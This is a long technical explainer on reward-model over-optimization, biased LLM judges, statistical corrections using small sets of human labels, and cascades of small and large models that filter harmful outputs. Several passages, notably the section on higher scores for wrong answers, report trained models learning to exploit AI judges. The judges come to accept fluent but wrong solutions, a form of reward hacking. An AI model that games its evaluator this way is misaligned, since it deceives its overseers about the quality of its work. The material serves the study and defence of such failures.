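Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let a proxy's score be the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Among responses with score *x*, the expected true quality is

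$$x \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has the same variance as the quality, only half of any improvement in the score reflects better quality. If the noise has a quarter of the variance, 80% does. In either case, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive for so many measurements. They called its score the gold reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Independent, normally distributed noise can't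 cause such a fall, so the smaller models must have had some other kind of error, such as overrating unusual responses.

This decline is *over-optimization*. The researchers tracked it against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's responses have moved from those it started with. For the method of generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest score, known as *best-of-n*, the gold reward followed

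$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after testing up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the loss of gold reward, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping early.

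*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of decline for DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model. The paper measures it using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Later work measured how much optimization a given number of labels can support. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

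$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. Ten times as many labels add only 2.3 to log *M*, so they justify only slightly more optimization. The formula fitted well for between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters again standing in for people.

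The trend persisted when Aouad and colleagues let 33.6% of the labels differ from the gold reward's ranking. This is only limited reassurance, because the flips were most likely when two responses were almost equally good, where a wrong label does the least harm. A good fit also shows only that the curve kept its shape, so the gains could still have been smaller.

### Higher scores for wrong answers

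Maths problems make over-optimization easy to see, because anyone can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths with a language model judging each solution without the correct answer. These are the results for a model with half a billion parameters and three judges from the same family:

| Judge's parameters | Correct answers, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
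|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |

The two larger judges hadn't changed, but the share of wrong answers they accepted from the model's own samples roughly tripled. A developer who tested the 3-billion-parameter judge only before training would have expected it to accept about a quarter of the wrong answers, but it ended up accepting six in seven.

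Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the largest ended up accepting nearly half of them. One answer it accepted was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. The trained model was producing fluent solutions with an error that the judge missed.

Wang ran a control that rewarded only correct answers, which helps to separate the judge's effect from the limits of the training. In the control, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 points, though it had not clearly improved with any judge. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge. The judge does seem to explain the falls to 25% and 9%, since accuracy stayed at about 32% in the control. Wang also used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which probably made the judges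 easier to exploit.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a model can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate, and that judges from other model families can also accept these answers. A second judge may therefore not catch them.

Training can also enlarge an error by turning a judge's tendency into a rule. In the experiment on capitals, one judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The trained model was stricter than the judge on former states, refusing 89%, and much more lenient on present-day ones, refusing 5%. Testing the judge alone would not have predicted either figure.

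### Are human labels unbiased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but are biased. This is about half right. Human labels are certainly noisy. Xu and colleagues used a model to find labels that looked wrong in two human preference datasets, then reversed them. This changed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other. DPO on the edited datasets improved a model more than DPO on the originals. Most of the reversals probably corrected errors, though some may have erased genuine but unusual preferences.

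Model labels have strong shared biases. In Yue and Vance's study, when one of four judges from different laboratories rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Model labels also contain noise, which shows up as conflicts between models' scores and their direct rankings.

The weakest part of the rule is its claim that human labels have little bias. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and other crowdworkers often missed the factual errors in fluent imitations of ChatGPT. Collecting more labels from the same groups of workers wouldn't have corrected either mistake.

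The evidence on length is more ambiguous. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on human labels and those trained on model labels both wrote longer responses than the starting model. People may like length for its own sake, but longer summaries can also contain more of what a reader needs.

People mostly agree on what counts as flattery when asked directly, as the raters in the EUDAIMONIA study did, but a preference label records only which response the rater thought was better. Preference labels from users may be more biased towards flattery than labels from contractors, even though users know better what they wanted. Users who rate their own conversations are the ones being complimented, while a paid rater has little reason to reward a compliment meant for someone else.

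Whether any of these preferences is a bias depends on what the developer wants to measure. Users' preference for a confident tone should count if the developer wants to predict which response they will choose, but it causes errors if the goal is accuracy. A model trained on human labels can then exploit that preference, just as a model trained on an AI judge's labels can exploit the judge's.

Choosing a judge by its agreement with people can also favor one that shares their biases. Suppose that in 10% of all pairs, people pick the longer response even though the shorter one is better, and that they are right about the rest. A perfect judge would agree with them 90% of the time. A judge that had learned their bias toward longer responses would agree 100% of the time, so a developer who chose by agreement alone would pick the biased judge.

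## Using a small number of human labels well

A few hundred human labels can make a biased judge useful, because they let a developer measure the bias and subtract it. The developer can correct an average of the judge's labels, or correct training that relies on them. The developer can also use the human labels on the items where the judge is least reliable. All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they don't remove any bias in those labels.

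### Correcting an average

Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs from a model, and the developer wants to know what share people would pass. People label 400 other outputs, picked at random, and pass 64% of them. The judge passes 71% of the same 400, so its pass rate is 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting 7 points from 70% gives an estimate of 63%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe this method and extend it to medians and regressions. For an average, the formula is

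$$\text{estimate} = J_{\text{many}} + \left(H_{\text{few}} - J_{\text{few}}\right)$$

*J*<sub>many</sub> is the judge's average on the large set, and *H*<sub>few</sub> and *J*<sub>few</sub> are the human and judge averages on the small one. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation. It requires no assumptions about the kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how often the judge and the people disagree. In this example they disagree on 80 of the 400 outputs:

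| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 230 | 54 | 284 |
| Judge fails | 26 | 90 | 116 |
| Total | 256 | 144 | 400 |

If *d* is the share of outputs on which they disagree, *g* is the gap between their pass rates, and *j* is the judge's pass rate on the large set, the 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}+\frac{j(1-j)}{N}}$$

where *n* is 400 and *N* is 10,000. With *d* at 0.20 and *g* at 0.07, the margin is ±4.4 points. The 400 human labels alone would give ±4.7. Getting from 4.7 to 4.4 without the judge would take about 50 more human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth only about 13% more labels. Running the judge on a million outputs would raise that to just 18%, because the uncertainty from the 400 would remain.

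A more accurate judge helps far more. If the judge disagreed with people on 5% of the outputs and passed 67% of the 400, the margin would shrink to ±2.4 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 1,600 of them, four times as many as the developer paid for.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. With the same 7-point gap but 25% disagreement, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the 400 human labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a remedy that takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones, and with that weight, adding the judge never reduces precision. For the judge with 20% disagreement, the best weight on the corrected estimate is 0.56, which gives a result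 of 63.4%. Using the judge then improves precision as much as adding about 42% more human labels would, instead of 13%.

The basic method requires the 400 outputs to come from the same source as the 10,000, which is easiest to guarantee by drawing both at random from one pool. It also requires a judge that hasn't learned from the labels on those 400. If the developer used those labels to improve the judge's prompt, the judge will probably do better on the 400 than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

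The correction also applies only to the model it was calculated for. According to the table, the judge passes 90% of acceptable outputs and 37.5% of unacceptable ones. Suppose a new model's outputs are acceptable 85% of the time and those two rates stay the same. The judge will pass 82% of the outputs, which is 3 points too low. Subtracting the old 7 points would give 75%, which is 10 points too low.

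Another method corrects for the rates at which the judge passes acceptable and unacceptable outputs. If *b* is the true share of acceptable outputs, the judge's overall pass rate should be 0.90*b* + 0.375(1 − *b*), so a pass rate of 82% implies that *b* is about 85%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into a statistical model, with a version for judges that are more reliable on some kinds of output than on others. The correction is useful when the share of acceptable outputs changes, but the judge's rates can change too, especially if the developer has trained the new model against the judge, so a fresh random sample for each model is safer.

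### How much a judge can save

Correcting each model separately matters most when a developer is comparing models that may be better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades other models by whether they give the same answers. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, A gives the same wrong answer 15 times and B does so 5 times. The judge therefore gives A 95 points and B 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

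Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the models answer yes-or-no questions and correctly answer every question that the judge does. Real models don't fully meet these conditions, but the effect is still visible. Using answers from Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, to grade the ten best models changed their ranking a great deal.

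A high agreement rate doesn't rule this out. A judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of items can overrate one model by up to 15 points and underrate another by up to 15. In the worst case, the developer can trust the judge's ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

Human labels can correct these errors, but Dorner and colleagues show that there is a limit to how many labels a judge can replace. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

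$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

even if it grades an unlimited number of outputs. Their main result is that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, this factor can't exceed two. The developer then still needs at least half as many human labels as without a judge.

For example, suppose the judge and the model each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. In the best case, they get different questions wrong. The judge then marks 20 of the model's answers as wrong, but only 10 of those are wrong. The other 10 are correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. If they get some of the same questions wrong, the judge marks those wrong answers as correct, and the factor is lower.

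In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely found label savings above a factor of two, and only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

This condition often doesn't hold. A large model that checks a small one can save much more, as in the example with 5% disagreement, where the model passed only 64% of the time. Giving the judge the correct answers, or letting it run the code it is grading, can also make it more accurate than the model it is judging. The bound applies when a developer has only an older model to judge a new one that may be the best available. Halving the number of expert labels can still save a lot of money, but people still have to do much of the work.

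### Correcting the training loss

The same subtraction works on the penalty that a model minimises in training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO. They have many pairs of responses that only a judge has labelled, and a smaller set that both the judge and people have labelled. If ℓ is the usual DPO penalty for a pair and its label, their debiased loss is

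$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} \ell(\text{judge's label}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w\,\bigl[\ell(\text{judge's label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\bigr]$$

The first part is ordinary DPO on *N* pairs with the judge's labels. The second uses *n* human-labelled pairs to estimate how much the judge's mistakes have distorted the first. The bracket is zero where the judge and the person agree, and where they disagree, the correction replaces the judge's penalty with the human one. With 10,000 judge-labelled pairs and 1,000 human-labelled ones, each correction has ten times the weight of one judge label, because it also represents similar mistakes that nobody checked.

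The weight *w* is needed when the two sets of responses come from different models. For each pair of responses, *w* is the pair's probability under the model that wrote the large set, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. If each response in the pair is twice as likely under the first model, *w* is 4. If one model wrote both sets, *w* is 1.

Xia and colleagues ran three main experiments with models of 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They started from correct preference labels, reversed 40% of them at random to imitate a poor judge, and then restored the correct label on a random fifth of the pairs. In a fourth experiment, a small language model supplied the poor labels and a larger one stood in for people. The two agreed on 62.4% of pairs. These are the win rates after training:

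| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The figures for film reviews come from a sentiment classifier and compare each model with its starting point. In the other experiments, a language model compared the responses with reference answers. The correction closed between 77% and 92% of the gap between mixed and correct labels when the errors were random flips, and 60% when they were a real model's mistakes.

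The fourth experiment is the most relevant, because random flips aren't systematic bias. But even that experiment used no human labels, and the model used in place of people also graded the results.

The comparison also leaves out the simple alternative of training only on the correctly labelled fifth. By the formula for random flips, it takes 25 labels with a 40% flip rate to match one correct label. The four-fifths that nobody checked would then add only about as much as correct labels on another 3% of the pairs. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from no longer giving the bad labels equal weight. A developer who tries the method should also train a model on the human labels alone, to see whether the judge's labels add anything.

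The theory behind the method assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's preferences and that the model being trained can represent the best policy. It also assumes that the human comparisons are independent, and that any response likely to appear in the large set had a reasonable chance of appearing in the human-labelled set. If such responses almost never appear in the human-labelled set, *w* becomes very large and a few human labels can dominate the training.

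Under these assumptions, the loss from having few human labels grows with √(disagreement rate/*n*), where *n* is the number of human labels. A judge that disagrees with people 5% of the time therefore needs only a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees 20% of the time. This result describes only how the error shrinks, so a developer can't use it to work out how many labels a real language model needs.

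Xia and colleagues also corrected IPO, which doesn't need the Bradley-Terry formula. The corrected version beat the uncorrected one on all three tasks. But on summaries, a simpler, uncorrected variant of IPO did slightly better than the corrected version (73.1% against 71.7%), and the model trained on correct labels scored much higher, at 85.3%.

### Finding the judge's weak spots

So far the human labels have covered a random sample. A developer who wants better training data, rather than a better measurement, can get more from each label by choosing which items people label.

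In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to direct the work of model judges. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, such as four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.

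Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. People therefore didn't label most of the difficult cases themselves. Their labels were used to find where the reward model was weak and to guide the language models. After about a million pairs, the rest of the process ran without people.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this process separately in the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over plain model labelling. These results come from a company testing its own product and cover only one round, but they suggest that the human labels mattered a great deal.

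How people labelled mattered too. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model gained 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point difference that Liu and colleagues found between similar sets of data before the test. Adding a description of what the user wanted and a guideline for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points. It reached 3.2 points when annotators also followed a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code. A smaller set of careful labels may therefore be more useful than a larger set of quick ones. The annotators had help from AI in making these labels, but they had to make the final decision.

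RLTHF, from Xu and colleagues, instead has people correct the pairs where the reward model is unsure or contradicts the language model's label, and keeps the language model's labels for the rest. This is simpler than the Skywork process and makes sense when the developer can pay for people to check every suspicious pair. Skywork's process extends each human label to similar cases, but relies on language models to do so correctly.

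RLTHF is also more likely to miss a consistent mistake. If the judge always rejects a certain kind of correct answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to reject it too, so the two will agree and the pair won't look suspicious. Skywork's process compares the reward model with human labels, so it can find such a mistake, but only if the human-labelled set contains that kind of answer.

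### Whose preferences the judge gets wrong

A model judge may predict some people's preferences much better than others'. Choosing items for people to label only by their effect on the judge's average performance can leave the people it serves worst no better off. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing whom to ask that accounts for this.

A small language model first predicts which of two responses each person would prefer, based on a written profile. The quality of the predictions for person *i*, *U*<sub>i</sub>, is one minus their average squared error. Asking the person about a pair reduces its error to zero. The value of asking is roughly

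$$\text{expected error} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is a priority the developer can give to a chosen group, and ρ (no longer a correlation) sets how much extra weight goes to people whose preferences the model predicts badly. With ρ = 1, everyone's improvement counts equally. With ρ = −5, the same improvement counts about 1.8 times as much for someone with a quality of 0.77 as for someone with 0.90.

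Nobody knows the small model's error on a pair before a human labels it, so Ding and colleagues estimate it with three larger models. If the small model gives response A an 80% chance and the larger models also average 80%, the expected squared error is 0.16. If the larger models average 30%, it is 0.46, and the pair gets higher priority for human labeling.

They tested the method on collections of invented people with simulated preferences. These are the results for one collection when the developer could ask about 20% of the pairs. The "chosen group" is a tenth of the people, picked at random to represent a group that a developer wants to favour:

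| How the pairs were chosen | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Welfare method, equal priority | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| Welfare method, extra weight for the chosen group and the badly served | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The method removed 47% of the error, compared with about 20% from asking about a random 20%. Giving the chosen group priority did little harm to everyone else here, but only because the badly served also got extra weight. Across the four main collections, doubling the group's priority without that extra weight sent more than a third of the questions to about a tenth of the people and lowered the scores of the worst served.

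The differences shrank after training. When Ding and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels, the method recovered 75–86% of the improvement that a full set of correct labels would have brought. The best competing method recovered 50–59%, but the gap between the two was only 0.3 to 0.5 points in absolute terms. In the two collections where they tested different priorities, the change moved each score by at most 0.13 points, so deciding whom to favour had almost no effect on the finished model in those collections.

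Real people took part only in a small final test, where 13 raters ranked responses by how well they suited a given profile. They ranked the method's responses above those from random selection and about level with those from full labelling. But the raters were judging what an invented person would like. The method also relies on the three larger models to identify who is badly served. If all four models are wrong about a group in the same way, their predictions will agree and the method is unlikely to ask that group for labels.

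### Showing human labels to the judge

A developer can also put human labels in the judge's prompt instead of using them for training. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PrivacyAlign* to judge whether an agent's message reveals something private, a question where social norms matter. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of responses. The annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, then chose the better response in each pair and explained why.

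The researchers labelled 30 of the pairs themselves with particular care and measured how well four leading models agreed with those labels. Average kappa on leaks was 0.45 when the models saw no annotations. It rose to 0.54 when they could read human annotations of the other response in the pair, and to 0.59 when they could also read annotations of the response they were judging. Tamber and colleagues treat 0.54 as the more realistic figure, because in practice a judge would score new responses that nobody had annotated. The original annotators' majority vote reached 0.62.

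The sample has only 60 responses, so the exact figures are uncertain. The judges also agreed with one another much more, and their average kappa on leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on a larger set of new responses. Part of that rise may come from all the judges following the same annotators, including when the annotators were wrong, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy than the comparison with the researchers' labels.

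The annotations also helped in training. Tamber and colleagues trained small models with two kinds of reward, one from a judge that was given the annotations for the request at hand and the other from a reward model trained on the whole set. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of responses that neither leaked nor left out anything important rose from 19.1% to 32.6% with the judge and to 26.1% with the reward model. Both cut leaks by about half, but the model trained with the reward model withheld more of what the user needed. The reward model had been trained only on preferences and leak labels, whereas the judge was also given the annotators' explanations and their remarks about omissions.

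The judges that measured these gains were given the same kind of annotations, which may have favoured the first method. The first method also works only for requests that people have already annotated, so it suits a fixed set of training requests or a benchmark but can't help with a new request from a user.

### Dividing 2,000 labels

A developer with 2,000 human labels has to decide how many to use for measurement and how many for improvement. This is one reasonable division:

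| Part | Labels | How to choose the items | What the labels are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 600 | At random from everything the judge labels: 500 items, 100 of them labelled twice | Measuring the judge's errors and correcting averages and training |
| Hard cases | 900 | Pairs on which judges disagree or have low confidence, and people whose preferences they predict badly | Training data and examples for the judge's prompt |
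| Sealed final test | 500 | Requests picked at random and set aside at the start | Measuring the finished model once |

The 100 second labels in the audit show how often people disagree with one another. The developer sets aside requests and money for the final test, in which people label the finished model's answers. Nobody should use these requests to choose a prompt, a judge or a version of the model, because that would make the result too favourable. If people pass 64% of the 500 answers, the margin of error is ±4.2 points. The judge that disagrees with people on 20% of answers would reduce the margin to about ±3.5 points if it graded 10,000 other answers.

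A system that blocks harmful outputs needs a different final test. If 5% of outputs are harmful, 500 random ones will include about 25. Even if the system catches all of them, its true miss rate could be 11%. The developer should move some of the 900 labels to a separate sealed set of harmful cases.

If the budget shrinks, the developer should cut labels for the hard cases before cutting the random audit. The corrections to averages and training depend on a sample that represents everything the judge labels, so the audit is worth keeping even though a judge with 20% disagreement will be right on about 400 of the audit's 500 items. Suppose a fifth of the items look hard, and the judge is wrong on half of those and on 12.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 20%, but a developer who checked only the hard cases would estimate it at 50%.

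In this example, half of the judge's mistakes are also among the items that look easy. A search for hard cases would miss them because it uses the same models to identify what is hard, while a random audit of 500 items would find about 50. The capitals of former states, which several judges wrongly rejected, made up 1.6% of the training questions, so the audit would include about eight, probably enough for an attentive reader to notice a pattern. It would include at most one item from a category a tenth of that size, and would probably miss the problem.

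## Putting a small model in front of costlier reviewers

A developer can have a small model decide the easy items and send the rest to larger models and people. How well this works depends on how good the small model is at the task and on which of its mistakes a later reviewer has a chance to correct.

### How well small models judge

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Two models, one of which was also a judge, first answered questions from eight benchmarks in maths, science and general reasoning. Each judge then read a question, the reference answer and one model's worked solution, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. A program determined the right verdict by comparing the solution's final answer with the reference.

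Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, was the best judge, with an accuracy of 89.55%. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, reached 87.81%. Size mattered more among the smallest models, where Qwen3-0.6B reached 76% and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 66%.

The judges were given the reference answer, so the test measured how well they could check a solution against it, not how well they could judge it unaided. Their overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the solutions were correct. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, the two models had answered 95% and 82% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every solution would have been right 89% of the time. The leading judges beat that on maths, with 92–97%, but scored only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

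Small models do much worse without a reference answer. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters to pick the best of four responses. The models averaged between 17% and 21% correct, depending on the form of the question, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. Ties and unusable answers may account for some of the shortfall, but these models were not reliable judges. This task was also harder than the one in *SLMJury*, so the missing reference answer doesn't explain the whole difference.

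The researchers raised the same models' average accuracy to 34.5% by changing the task. They showed a model only the response, had it guess the request, and scored the response by how many words the guess shared with the real request. Most of the gain came from spotting off-topic responses, where accuracy reached 60%. Accuracy on factual errors and maths was 27–28%, barely above chance. The researchers left out the benchmark's safety questions because the right response to those is a refusal, so there is no evidence that the method works as a safety filter.

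The best prompt for a small judge also depends on the task. Laddha and colleagues tested 13 of their judges with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and with a limit of 8,192, which left room for reasoning. Eight of the 13 judged maths better with the quick verdict, and eight judged general questions better with reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

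Quick verdicts are cheaper, though probably not by the factor of nearly 800 that Laddha and colleagues calculate. They assume that the reasoning uses the whole token limit, and they ignore the cost of reading the prompt. If the prompt has 500 tokens and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, a 10-token verdict costs as much as 550 input tokens and a 1,000-token verdict costs ten times that.

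A model that is good at right-or-wrong verdicts isn't necessarily good at open-ended scoring. When the judges scored the conversations in MT-Bench, Phi-4 came only ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21, while a version of it with extra training in reasoning came first, with 0.57. But these correlations were with the scores of two large models, not of people. On a set of summaries that people had scored, Phi-4 came first, with a correlation of 0.52. It is therefore hard to tell whether Phi-4 judges conversations poorly or just uses different criteria from the two large models.

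Two low-cost ways to improve a small judge either barely helped or made it worse. The best panel of three judges reached 89.61% accuracy, a gain of 0.06 points, because the leading judges made mostly the same mistakes. Having judges debate their verdicts lowered accuracy. Prompt wording could also lower it substantially. An instruction to be lenient cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87% to 77%, but barely affected the strongest judges.

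### What a cheaper judge saves

Larger judges usually agree with people more often, but they cost more. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, had judges compare AI-written articles with Wikipedia articles on the same subjects, using 39 criteria for good encyclopedia writing. They checked six judges against 390 human verdicts:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cost per article |
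|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | $0.132 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | $0.128 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.7% | $0.071 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.4% | $0.024 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | $0.026 |
| Qwen3-80B | 72.3% | Run on the researchers' own hardware |

GPT-5-mini costs a fifth as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and disagrees with people 1.6 times as often. The 390 verdicts come from only ten pairs of articles, so adjacent judges in the table could easily swap ranks, but the ten-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini is more credible.

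A cascade tries to get most of the accuracy of the first at closer to the price of the second. If the cheap judge costs *c* per item, the expensive one costs *C*, and the cheap judge passes on a share *q* of the items, the average cost is

$$c + qC$$

This average cost is less than *C* as long as *q* is below 1 − *c*/*C*. With GPT-5-mini in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cascade saves money if GPT-5-mini sends fewer than 80% of the articles on to Gemini. If it sends 40%, the average cost is about $0.079, which is 40% less than using Gemini alone. How much accuracy the cascade keeps depends on whether that 40% includes most of the articles GPT-5-mini gets wrong.

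### A filter that settles what it passes

A small model can decide which items to send to the next reviewer in two ways. A *filter* looks for bad items, sends on every item it flags and approves the rest. A *deferring judge* approves or rejects an item when it is confident and sends on the rest. A filter suits cases where bad items are rare. Anthropic's approval classifier for Claude Code also works in two stages.

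Suppose a developer has 100,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. A small model catches 95% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A larger model then reviews only the flagged items. It keeps the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and on 4% of the harmless ones, and people review what is left:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
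| Small model flags | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Larger model keeps the flag | 85.5 | 199.8 | About 285 |

The larger model reads only about 5% of the items. GPT-4o was more than 15 times as expensive as GPT-4o mini (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025, *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*). At a price ratio of 15, the two stages together cost 12% as much as running the larger model on everything.

The filter also makes better use of human reviewers' time. Fewer than 2% of the small model's flags are correct, compared with 30% of those that remain after the second stage.

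But 14 or 15 harmful items get through, because the small model misses 5 and the larger one wrongly clears 9 or 10. The share of harmful items that reaches a person is the product of the two catch rates, 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so another stage of the same kind can only lower it. Even if the larger model and the people made no mistakes, the 5 items the small model approved would still get through, because no later reviewer sees them.

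The developer can reduce the losses by making either stage flag more. Which one to change depends on where the harmful items are escaping and how many false alarms the change adds:

| Setting | Items people see | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 285 | 14.5 |
| Small model catches 99% but wrongly flags 15% | 689 | 10.9 |
| Larger model keeps 97% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 592 | 7.9 |

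In this example it is better to adjust the second stage, which was missing more of the harmful items. A developer who assumed that the small model was the main problem would have added more human work for less benefit.

The 90% in this calculation is the larger model's catch rate on items the small model has already flagged. A developer who measures it on all harmful items may get a lower figure, because the items the small model misses are probably hard for the larger one too. Multiplying two catch rates from separate tests would then make the cascade look worse than it is. A safer method is to run the whole cascade on one set of known harmful items and count how many reach the end.

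### Checking the items that passed

The small model approved 94,910 items, including 5 harmful ones that the developer can find only by checking approved items. A random audit is therefore necessary, but a small one will probably miss harm this rare. A sample of 500 approved items has less than a 3% chance of including any of the five. The developer would have to check about 43,000, nearly half, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

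An audit of a few hundred items is still worth doing, because it can reveal a much larger failure. If users discover a way of phrasing harmful requests that the small model never flags, and 1% of all items soon take that form, a sample of 500 will contain about five of them. Nothing else in the cascade would show the problem, because the number of flags would hardly change and the larger model and human reviewers would keep reviewing the same kinds of items.

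A test set of harmful cases is much more efficient than a random audit for harms the developer already knows about. But it can't include kinds of harm nobody has thought of, so it doesn't replace the audit.

The developer can also extend the audit by having the larger model read a random tenth of the approved items, with people checking whatever it flags. At the same price ratio of 15, this adds about 80% to the cost of running the models. On average, the sample would include one missed item for every two batches of 100,000, so the developer would have to collect results over many batches. This check can't reveal harmful items that both models classify as harmless, which is a reason to have people read some of the approved items themselves.

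### A judge that passes on what it is unsure of

Preference labels have no rare bad class to look for, and a mistake in either direction does about the same damage. It therefore makes more sense to use a deferring judge, which passes cases it is unsure about to a costlier reviewer. The developer has to choose how confident the judge must be for its verdict to be final.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose that threshold so that the judge's verdicts agree with people at a rate the developer sets in advance. The method starts with a better measure of confidence, because the probability a judge gives to its own choice tends to be far too high. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbot responses, this probability differed from how often it actually agreed with people by 22 percentage points on average. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gap was 37 points.

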